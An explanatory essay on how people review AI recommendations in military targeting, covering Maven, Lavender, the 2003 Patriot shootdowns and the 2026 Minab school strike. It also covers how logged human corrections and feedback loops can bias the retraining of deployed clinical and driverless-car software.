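An officer who reviews a proposed target, like the Waymo agent in Austin, answers a question about a place they see only on a screen and may lack a fact that would change the answer. The officer often has more time and more colleagues to ask, but wrongly approving a target can kill people.

### Software that recommends and weapons that select targets

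*Decision-support* software recommends or ranks options while a person formally decides. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System is the best-known military example. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, a CNN report by Lyngaas, describes a video in which the Pentagon's chief AI officer demonstrates the system, which identifies possible targets and moves them into a workflow for military leaders to consider. He said staff had previously needed eight or nine separate systems and moved detections between them by hand.

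Other systems select and attack targets themselves. Just Security cites the V2U, a drone that Russia deployed in February 2025. It can reportedly find, choose and attack a target without a radio link to an operator. Outsiders can't always tell whether a weapon chose its own target. A 2021 UN report described the possible autonomous use of a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, against retreating forces in Libya, but the manufacturer disputes that it acted autonomously.

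Most rules and negotiations concern autonomous weapons, although a program that proposes targets for a whole campaign can affect far more attacks than one autonomous drone. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon counts as semi-autonomous if an officer approves each target, no matter how much of the earlier work software did. Just Security notes that it is unclear how the directive would classify AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation.

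### What a reviewer must establish

Before approving an attack, a reviewer needs answers to at least four questions:

| Question | What software can supply | What it usually can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| What is the object? | Detections, coordinates and matches with other intelligence | Whether it is a decoy, or whether several sources repeat one old mistake |
| What do people use the site for now? | Recent images, and changes between images | What happens indoors, or a change of use that nobody recorded |
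| How many civilians would the attack harm? | Estimates of blast damage and of the usual number of people nearby | Who is there at that hour, and whether the harm would be excessive |
| Does the officer have legal authority to attack? | Lists of protected sites and the relevant rules | How the law applies to this attack |

Software helps most with the first question, because its detectors are trained to answer it. A confidence score of 95% for "military building" applies only to that question, and it can mislead a reviewer who takes it as a score for the whole proposal.

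In British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether the forces could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser considers whether they should, according to War on the Rocks. It gives the hypothetical case of an enemy commander who is secretly exploring a ceasefire. Killing him might be legal but still ruin the talks.

An officer can be misled even when several sources agree. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to an approaching enemy, so he authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. No AI was involved. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped, but he opposes letting it make the decision.

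### Experiments with the public, students and air-battle staff

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2024) tested how people use advice in a simple military task. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the US, China and Russia, had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. They could change their answers after seeing advice from a human analyst or an AI system, which the researchers described as either more or less competent.

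People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course might therefore turn an officer's distrust into too much trust, though the experiment can't show this because the researchers did not assign people different amounts of knowledge.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested more than 500 people, students in one experiment and online participants in another. Participants briefly saw a series of aerial images marked as showing enemies or civilians. They then saw one image again without its mark, identified it from memory and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could then change their minds. When it disagreed, they reversed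 their identification in 58% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second. The University of California, Merced, where Holbrook works, reports that accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

The participants knew that the robot could be wrong, but not that its advice was worthless. Someone who barely remembers an image may reasonably expect a machine to have a better record of it. The experiment shows how readily people give up an uncertain judgement, which matters for an officer with a blurred image and little time. It didn't test how often officers would give up their judgement if they could reopen the image and call an analyst.

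The US Air Force's 2025 trials involved people who do the job, but they measured planning rather than whether people caught the software's errors. Staff and software received the same simulated air-battle problems and proposed ways to respond. In September, Major General Robert Claude said that people had taken about 16 minutes to produce three plans in one exercise, while software took about eight seconds to produce ten. He added that not all of the software's plans were completely viable. The Air Force later reported a trial in which the best software's plans were 97% viable, compared with 48% for people, who took about 19 minutes.

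That second comparison is between the best program and people in general, and the Air Force both ran the trial and reported the results. A commander also carries out only one plan, so staff need to choose a good one. Checking ten plans at two minutes each would take 20 minutes, longer than the people in the first exercise needed to write their three. The published figures don't show how many bad plans an officer would have caught.

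None of these experiments can tell an army what share of wrong AI recommendations its own headquarters would catch. Officers' training, legal advice and colleagues should help. But experienced radiologists and doctors with AI training also followed wrong advice, so expertise is unlikely to remove the problem. Headquarters also have their own difficulties, such as junior analysts who hesitate to contradict a general.

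### The 2003 Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, they hit a British Tornado, killing both crew members. On 2 April, they hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The British inquiry into the first case found that Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, was not working. The battery lacked some of its communications equipment, so the crew had little information about the wider air traffic. They believed they were under attack, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

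A person approved the shot, but almost all the evidence they had came from the Patriot system itself. The inquiry also criticised the crew's training, which had prepared them to react quickly and trust Patriot rather than to recognise false alarms.

A US Defense Science Board task force reached a similar conclusion in 2005, finding that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and calling for more operator control. It also pointed out that real targets were rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the software mistook one sortie in 20,000 for a missile, it would produce about two false alarms alongside the nine real missiles.

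Waiting was also dangerous, because those nine missiles were real and a crew that hesitated might have let one through. Better identification signals and a link to other radars would have helped more than telling the crew to be careful, since either could have given them a reason to doubt what the screen showed.

### Lavender: the allegations and the army's reply

In April 2024, the Israeli magazine *+972* and its Hebrew partner *Local Call* published an investigation into Lavender, an Israeli army AI system, based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to the officers, Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants, and at its peak it had marked up to 37,000. They said the army knew from a sample that about 10% of the markings were wrong. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a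 man.

The Israeli army replied that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". The army described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack. It said analysts must independently examine each target and confirm that an attack would comply with international law.

The dispute is about what the software did and how carefully people checked it. Neither side has published records that would settle this, such as the time spent on each case or the number of proposals that analysts rejected. The officers' account is serious evidence because they had direct experience and several described similar practices. But they were anonymous, and outsiders can't verify the 10% figure or how the army selected the sample.

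If their account is right, the check could catch hardly any of the important errors. Checking a target's sex would remove a woman marked by mistake, but not a male civilian with a similar name or a second-hand phone. For those men, *c* in the earlier error formula would be close to zero. Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700 people, though the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list.

### What is known about the Minab school strike

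On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American strikes hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The investigative outlet Drop Site News counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to an NPR interview in WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

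NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'* summarises a Bloomberg investigation that gives the most detailed account of AI's role. The school stood on land that a naval unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards had previously occupied. Nobody had corrected its classification as a Guards facility, and it went into Maven with other potential targets while the military was preparing for the war. Unnamed officials said that it became one of the recommended targets for the first day, and that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, had relied too much on Maven's AI.

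| Question | Public evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Who hit the school? | A preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the US responsible, and NPR confirmed this | Well supported, although the US first denied striking the area |
| Why was it a target? | Reports of outdated targeting information since March | Consistent, but the Pentagon has not published its findings |
| Did Maven recommend it? | Unnamed officials told Bloomberg that it did | Reported, without official confirmation |
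| Did reliance on AI contribute? | Bloomberg says Pentagon investigators found that it did | Reported, without a public finding |
| Did a person approve it? | General statements that people make such decisions | Likely, but no public record shows who approved it |
| What did the reviewers check? | No public account | Unknown |

David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said in October that a human had decided, "helped by AI with targeting". He presented this as his belief, not as the finding of an inquiry. His statement doesn't contradict Bloomberg's account, because a person can make the final decision and still rely too much on a recommendation.

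The reported Minab error began before Maven recommended anything. An outdated classification can mislead people without AI, as it did in 1999, when NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade partly because American databases did not show its new location. Maven may only have passed on the error, or it may have made the error worse by giving the site a high priority or making the site falsely appear to have been checked. To tell which happened, investigators would need to know what the screen showed, how old the imagery was, and whether staff normally looked for newer evidence.

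The inquiry opened in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for several months, and sources said the Pentagon intended to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. The report was still unpublished on 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which adds that a UN mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

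President Trump at first blamed Iran without evidence, then said in June that "mistakes are made", according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force the Pentagon to hand over the report. The Straits Times says the House version sets the deadline at 30 days after the inquiry is completed, which gives officials a reason to keep calling it unfinished.

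A military headquarters could test for this kind of error without waiting for the report, by seeding an exercise's target list with sites whose use changed years ago. Some should be sites that Maven ranks highly, because reviewers may be least inclined to question those.

### The case for speed

General Michael Kurilla, who led Central Command until 2025, has said that the command built a system able to attack more than a thousand targets every 24 hours. According to Lyngaas, he argues that AI gives commanders an advantage by coherently combining hundreds of thousands of data points. In September, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command to supply the armed forces with autonomous systems. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

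Armed forces have good reasons to want faster analysis. A missile launcher may move before a slow staff finishes its analysis, and an enemy that decides faster can attack first. Speed could also help the officers reviewing AI recommendations if software gathered the evidence in a minute and left them the rest of the hour to examine it.

War on the Rocks calculates that a thousand strikes a day leaves about 86 seconds per decision, which assumes that one team decides on every strike in turn. With 20 teams working in parallel, each would have almost 29 minutes per decision. The time available therefore depends as much on staffing as on the number of strikes, and Maven can reduce the staff needed. Probasco's study reported that about 20 people using the system could match the output of a targeting cell that had needed some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If an army uses all the time saved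 to cut staff or attack more targets, reviewers get no extra time to check each recommendation.

Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, writes that the US reportedly aims for 1,000 strikes in an hour. This may distort a goal in Probasco's study, where an army corps wanted to make 1,000 decisions an hour about possible targets, including decisions not to attack. Even so, a single team working at that rate would have 3.6 seconds per decision.

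More time to check a target doesn't guarantee a better judgement. In Kabul in August 2021, an American drone crew watched a white car for about eight hours before a strike that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The observers mistook an aid worker's errands for bombing preparations. The Minab site was also on a list drawn up before the war, so urgency on the day can't by itself explain why nobody corrected the entry.

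### Does a person's approval show control?

Hegseth told senators, "We follow the law and humans make decisions," and said that AI was not making lethal decisions. A Pentagon official told CNN that responsibility for the lawful use of AI lies with the operator and the chain of command, not with the software. This matters legally because a commander can't escape responsibility by blaming a program.

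Critics question whether an officer reviewing AI recommendations can prevent a mistake. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, argues that reviewers trust software too readily and receive more proposals than they can verify. She wants binding rules that require meaningful human control, including a responsible person for every targeting decision.

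Hehir is right that an approval proves little by itself. A short review does not prove that the check failed, however, because an officer may need only seconds to confirm a target that a team examined the day before. The share of errors that reviewers catch would be better evidence, but neither the Pentagon nor its critics have published that figure for Maven.

Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that an inquiry into Minab would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and any AI output. An officer can answer that only if the system keeps good records. War on the Rocks notes that investigators of the Kabul strike could reconstruct what analysts saw and assumed, and warns that nobody can learn from a recommendation if its origin can't be traced. Records are already a problem, as Hehir reports that when asked about civilian deaths in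 Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had been used.

A useful log would save the recommendation exactly as the reviewer saw it, with the date of every source. It would also record what else the reviewer opened, who disagreed, and why the commander approved or rejected the target.

War on the Rocks also proposes a second AI that challenges each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. This might have helped at Minab if the second system had searched for evidence that the old classification was wrong. But if both systems used the same outdated database, they would probably have produced the same result. The devil's-advocate experiment found that constant objections can also make people reject good advice, so an army should test such a system with planted errors before relying on it.

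### Directive 3000.09 and the dispute with Anthropic

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last reissued in January 2023, does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires senior officials to review many of them before development and again before use. The US told the UN in 2016 that the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" was deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. That flexibility also makes a violation hard to identify.

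The directive may soon change. Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported in June that the president was directing the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster. The president's memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, which would have ended in early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has done so. Just Security recommends that the Pentagon define "specific target group" more precisely and explain how the rules apply to AI that plans operations.

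A related dispute is over who may set limits on military use of AI. Anthropic, whose model Claude was part of Maven during the Iran war, refused to allow Claude to be used in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the model for any lawful purpose. It blacklisted the company in early 2026, and Hegseth called Anthropic's chief executive an "ideological lunatic". An American appeals court has since upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline on the page of C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

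Both sides have reasonable concerns. A military can't easily depend on a supplier that may object to a lawful operation, while a developer may know that its model is too unreliable for a particular job. But Anthropic's condition on weapons would not have prevented the use of AI reported at Minab, where the software recommended a target and people are said to have made the decision. To address that risk, a contract would need terms on how staff verify recommendations, such as a maximum age for imagery.

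### British policy

Britain's Ministry of Defence doesn't rule out AI in weapons, but its *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in those that identify, select and attack targets. As with the American phrase, the amount of involvement depends on the circumstances. In 2023, a House of Lords committee recommended that the government adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined.

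Britain's 2025 Strategic Defence Review promised a "digital targeting web" connecting sensors, commanders and weapons by 2027. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) raises concerns about human control and civilian casualties in Britain's plans, and about the Ministry of Defence's failure to record civilian harm. If nobody counts the civilians harmed in approved strikes, the ministry can't tell how many mistakes its human reviewers missed.

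### The November 2026 UN conference

The 128 parties to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do about autonomous weapons. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the US, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so any country can block a decision.

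The conference gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate one. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) adds that some formal sessions were cancelled because of Russian objections over procedure, and that some observers want states to prepare for talks outside the convention.

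Countries that wanted to ban landmines and cluster munitions obtained treaties, but the US, Russia and China never joined either one. A treaty on autonomous weapons that these countries did not join could still influence what other armies buy, but it would not bind the armies developing the technology fastest.

Even a strong treaty might have little effect on Maven, because the talks concern weapons that select and attack targets with little or no human involvement, while Maven recommends targets for people to approve. Unless the experts extend their work to decision-support systems, each country will continue to set its own rules on how carefully an officer must check these recommendations.

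## Returning reviewed outputs to a deployed system

When a radiologist dismisses an alert as a false alarm or an officer rejects a proposed target, that decision can improve the next version of the software if the organisation records it and later learns whether it was right. The second step is harder, partly because the check itself changes what gets recorded.

### From log to release

1. **Log.** The system saves each output, the software version, what the person did and, once known, the outcome. It also records whether the person saw the output before deciding.
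2. **Select labels.** The team decides which entries are reliable enough to train on.
3. **Retrain.** Engineers train a new version on old and new labels together, because a model trained only on recent cases can lose earlier abilities.
4. **Retest.** The team compares the new version with the old one on cases that neither has trained on.
5. **Release.** The new version goes to a few sites first, and the old one stays available in case something goes wrong.

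The second step needs the most judgement:

| Log entry | Value as a label |
|---|---|
| The person answered before seeing the output | Good, though the person can still be wrong |
| The person changed the output | Good once a second person has confirmed the change and the reason for it |
| The person accepted the output | Weak, because the person may hardly have looked |
| Nobody checked the output | None |

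A correction can also be wrong. If Waymo had trained its software on the remote agent's "No" in Austin, the software would have learned to treat a loading school bus as an ordinary one.

### Adjusting a system without retraining it

*Advances in Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare*, a 2026 review from Deakin University in Australia, separates feedback that retrains a model from feedback that leaves its weights unchanged. The simplest feedback of the second kind is an override, which replaces one output. The Deakin researchers also propose "moderation", in which clinicians edit a prediction before anyone uses it, change the model's inputs, or adjust a setting such as the alarm threshold within fixed limits.

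A ward with too many false sepsis alarms could raise the threshold the same day, without waiting for a new model. But a higher threshold also misses more cases of sepsis and doesn't correct the model's mistakes in ranking patients. The reviewers warn that such adjustments can make a system perform differently from the version its developer validated, so the hospital should log and limit them.

The evidence on either approach is thin. Of the 3,466 records the reviewers found, only 15 studies met their criteria, partly because the criteria were narrow. Five retrained a model on feedback, and the other ten let people override or assess outputs without changing the model. Some of the 15 were far from routine use. CLARUS, for example, is a prototype that its developers tried on synthetic data and a kidney-cancer dataset. The reviewers call for prospective studies that measure the effect on patients.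 *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that academic medicine rewards new models and has no systematic science of maintaining them.

### Misses that never reach the log

Suppose software screens 10,000 cases, and clinicians check only those it flags. These figures are invented:

| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
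| Flagged and checked | 80 | 220 | 300 |
| Not flagged, not checked | 20 | 9,680 | 9,700 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The log shows 80 correct flags, 220 false alarms and no misses, so the software's sensitivity appears to be 100%. It is actually 80%, because the software missed 20 cases that nobody checked. This is verification bias, and retraining on the log can make it worse. The log contains many false alarms, which teach the model to flag less, but none of the cases it missed. If engineers label every unchecked case as negative, those 20 cases will be labelled incorrectly.

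The remedy is to check a random sample of unflagged cases, but only about one in 485 of them is positive, so the sample has to be large:

| Unflagged cases checked | Misses found on average | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 35% |
| 1,350 | 3 | 5% |
| 4,850 | 10 | About one in a million |

A team that checks 500 unflagged cases and finds one miss would estimate 19 misses in all, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from one to more than 100, which puts sensitivity between about 43% and 99%. If the team instead checks half of the unflagged cases and finds ten misses, the plausible range narrows to between 13 and 32 misses, which puts sensitivity between 71% and 86%.

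The fewer cases the software misses, the more unflagged cases people must check to find a miss. When the pool of cases is very large, a 95% chance of finding at least one miss requires a sample of about three divided by the miss rate. If one in 5,000 unflagged cases is a miss, people must check about 15,000.

The team can reduce the work by checking more of the cases that the software nearly flagged. Suppose the 700 unflagged cases with the highest risk scores contain 15 of the 20 misses. The team checks all 700 and a random tenth of the other 9,000, and counts each miss it finds in the second group as ten. These 1,600 checks would find 15 or 16 misses on average, compared with about three in a simple random sample of the same size. The team still has to sample the low-scoring cases because they include the model's most confident errors.

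Labels can also disappear because people follow the software's advice. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulated software that advises clinicians not to order a laboratory test when it is confident of the result. If clinicians always comply, the hospital never learns the results for the most confident predictions. Clinicians sometimes ignore the advice, but often for reasons that aren't in the patient's record, so the tests they order are not a fair sample. The proposed remedy is to make selection depend only on the model's prediction and a random number, so that the team knows each case's chance of selection and can weight the results correctly.

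### Accepted outputs that repeat the model's errors

If a hospital treats every accepted output as a correct label, the next model is trained on the previous one's mistakes. Physicians who used CORA, the dermatology system, gave a wrong final answer on 61 of the 92 questions that CORA got wrong. Training on those answers would have added 61 errors to the data.

In intensive care, a wrong prediction can cause the outcome it predicted. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, describe a model that wrongly classifies a patient as dying. Doctors switch the patient to palliative care only, the patient dies, and the prediction appears correct in the record. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this a self-fulfilling feedback loop.

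Adam and colleagues simulated the effect with data on about 31,000 intensive-care cases. They trained models to predict death within 48 hours, then updated them on each later year's records up to 2019. In the main tests, every false alarm became a positive label. If 5% of 10,000 patients die and the model gives false alarms for 19% of the rest, 1,805 survivors are labelled positive alongside the 500 patients who died.

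The 19% false-alarm rate comes from choosing the alarm threshold with the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall. A stricter threshold cut the rate to 9%, and the models that used it performed better on average after 2002. Simpler networks were also less affected by frequent false alarms, because they were less able to memorise the wrong labels.

Correcting labels helped more than the researchers expected. A model with a 20% false-alarm rate degraded less when people corrected a random half of its errors than a model with a 10% rate and no correction, even though about the same number of errors reached the first update in both cases. Real reviewers, though, catch the obvious errors and accept the plausible ones, so the remaining errors are more alike and easier for the next model to learn.

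The simulation assumes that every false alarm flips a label, which is far worse than would happen in most hospitals. But Adam and colleagues point out that a *silent trial*, the hospital equivalent of silent running in cars, can't detect the problem, because predictions that clinicians don't see can't affect the labels. After deployment, the corrupted records can make a deteriorating model appear stable or even improving. A hospital therefore needs to keep adding new cases to its blind-labelled test set.

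### Warnings that look false because treatment worked

A correct warning can also produce a misleading label. If software warns that a patient is about to deteriorate and doctors prevent it, the record shows a warning followed by no emergency, just as it would after a false alarm. A model retrained on such records learns to stop warning about patients whom doctors can help.

St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used CHARTwatch to give warnings of this kind on medical wards since October 2020. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) used surveys and patient records to follow 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians had already expected 36, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. The researchers also evaluated the effect of retraining the model in scenarios where alerts prevented 10%, 30% or 50% of the bad outcomes.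 The 10% scenario was closest to the hospital's experience. For CHARTwatch, each retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, but the changes added up over time.

Their remedy was to leave out patients who had an alert but no bad outcome. This removes the misleading labels along with many correct ones. Suppose 40 of 100 patients with alerts would have deteriorated without help, and treatment saves 10% of them, or four patients. The records then show 36 emergencies and 64 apparent false alarms, 60 of which are real false alarms. If all 64 are left out, the model can't learn from those 60 and may overestimate the risk for similar patients. Colacci and colleagues say only that the method "may help".

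A hospital would get cleaner data by withholding some patients' warnings at random, but withholding a useful warning is hard to justify. It may be better to have clinicians who don't know about the alert review some of the 64 records and judge which patients needed the treatment they received. Their judgements would be imperfect, but they could distinguish a patient who received urgent antibiotics from one who received no new treatment.

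The same problem affects other models. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) found that replacing a risk score that already guides treatment leads to miscalibrated predictions (*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*). HealthITAnalytics' *Predictive Models May Negatively Impact the Performance of Future Tools* describes a simulation in which one model prompted better care, which altered the records available to later models.

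Treatment can also hide that a model is getting worse. One way to monitor a model is to check its predictions on patients who received only standard care. If clinicians treat nearly everyone the model rates as high-risk, few high-risk patients are left to check. In a simulation in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), greater trust in the model substantially delayed the alarm when the change mainly affected high-risk patients, but made little difference when the change was spread more evenly.

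### Testing an update before release

Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) note that clinical models need updates as patients and their surroundings change, but updates can introduce new risks. One risk is that an update only seems to improve the model. If a team tries 20 updates that change nothing important, and each has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes an "acceptance gate" to block such false improvements. A simpler precaution is to set some test cases aside and use them only once, for the final candidate.

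An update can also introduce new errors even when it reduces the total. Suppose the old version gets 200 of 10,000 cases wrong and the new one 180, with 100 errors in common. The new version then makes 80 mistakes that staff have never seen. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) uses the term *update opacity* for users' difficulty in understanding how or why an update has changed a system's behaviour. Release notes should therefore include examples of cases where the answer has changed.

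### Approval in advance or a recall afterwards

In the US, a developer normally needs new authorisation from the FDA before significantly changing medical software. Under a law passed in December 2022, the developer can instead submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which lists the intended changes, explains how the developer will retrain and test the software, and assesses the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the developer can release any update that follows it without applying again.

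An FDA discussion paper from 2019 gives the example of software that monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. In the example, a plan allows the developer to retrain the software on new data to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity doesn't fall. But if the developer finds that the software can also predict instability before it starts, the developer must get a new review before claiming this.

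Even this modest change depends on good labels. If the test counts every alarm without a later emergency as false, it will include alarms that led doctors to prevent an emergency. A new version that misses those patients will then appear to give fewer false alarms. Its measured sensitivity won't fall either, because the test measures sensitivity only on patients who did deteriorate. The update could therefore meet both targets and still be more dangerous.

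No federal agency approves driverless-car software before release. If a company finds a safety defect, it must file a recall with NHTSA, even when the remedy is a download. Waymo's first recall went as follows:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 December 2023 | In Phoenix, a Waymo car hits a pickup truck that is being towed backwards at an angle. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hits the same truck. Nobody is hurt. |
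| After the crashes | Waymo finds that its software predicted the truck's path wrongly, because the truck was pointing in a different direction from the tow truck. |
| 20 December | Waymo starts to install a fix. |
| 12 January 2024 | The whole fleet has the fix. |
| February 2024 | Waymo files the recall, which covers 444 cars. |

Waymo updated every car within 32 days of the first crash, before the recall became public. This speed is valuable because every car in a fleet has the same fault, as the second crash showed. But no outside body had agreed beforehand how Waymo should test the fix. The school-bus violations that continued after a later recall show that a fix can be incomplete. A change control plan for driverless cars could set the tests in advance and still let a company release an urgent fix within days.

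### Damage assessments and civilian-harm data

After a strike, military analysts assess whether the weapon hit and what it destroyed. Their assessment gives targeting software a fairly good label for the weapon's accuracy but a weak one for the choice of target, since pictures of a ruin seldom show what the building was used for. The analysts may also rely on the intelligence that led to the strike and repeat any mistakes in it.

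Records of civilian harm could reveal some wrong choices. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (2026) reviewed how the Pentagon had carried out its 2022 plan to reduce such harm through 133 actions under 11 objectives. It reported on 13 May that the Pentagon had made progress until February 2025 but had not fully achieved any of the objectives by the end of September, when the plan's last phase ended.

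One of the actions was to build a data platform that would store reports of civilian harm and lessons learned in a standard form. It was on track for first use on 1 October 2025, but the Army stopped funding it and it was never delivered. The inspector general warned that the Pentagon might not be complying with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires. The under secretary for policy replied that the centre responsible for civilian protection was still operating, and rejected the recommendation to draw up a compliance plan.

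Earlier, in 2021, the same office also found that Central Command's reviews and reports of civilian casualties might contain errors and omissions.

In May 2026, Central Command's chief, Admiral Brad Cooper, said he knew of one active civilian-casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions used in the war with Iran, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). He also said the US had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The monitoring group Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents. Some of these may be unconfirmed, but the gap shows why developers can't use "no investigation" as a label for "no civilian harm", since that would record almost every strike in the war as a success.

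A more useful dataset would have a separate label for "unknown". The military would also investigate a random sample of strikes, including those nobody complained about, and compare its findings with outside reports. That requires staff, but The Intercept reports that the civilian protection centre shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, while Central Command's team went from ten to one.

The centre has developed an AI assistant that analyses information about civilians in an area of operations. In an Army exercise, it reportedly cut the time needed to produce an assessment by 97%. That figure doesn't measure accuracy, which the Army will find it difficult to check without reliable records of who was harmed.
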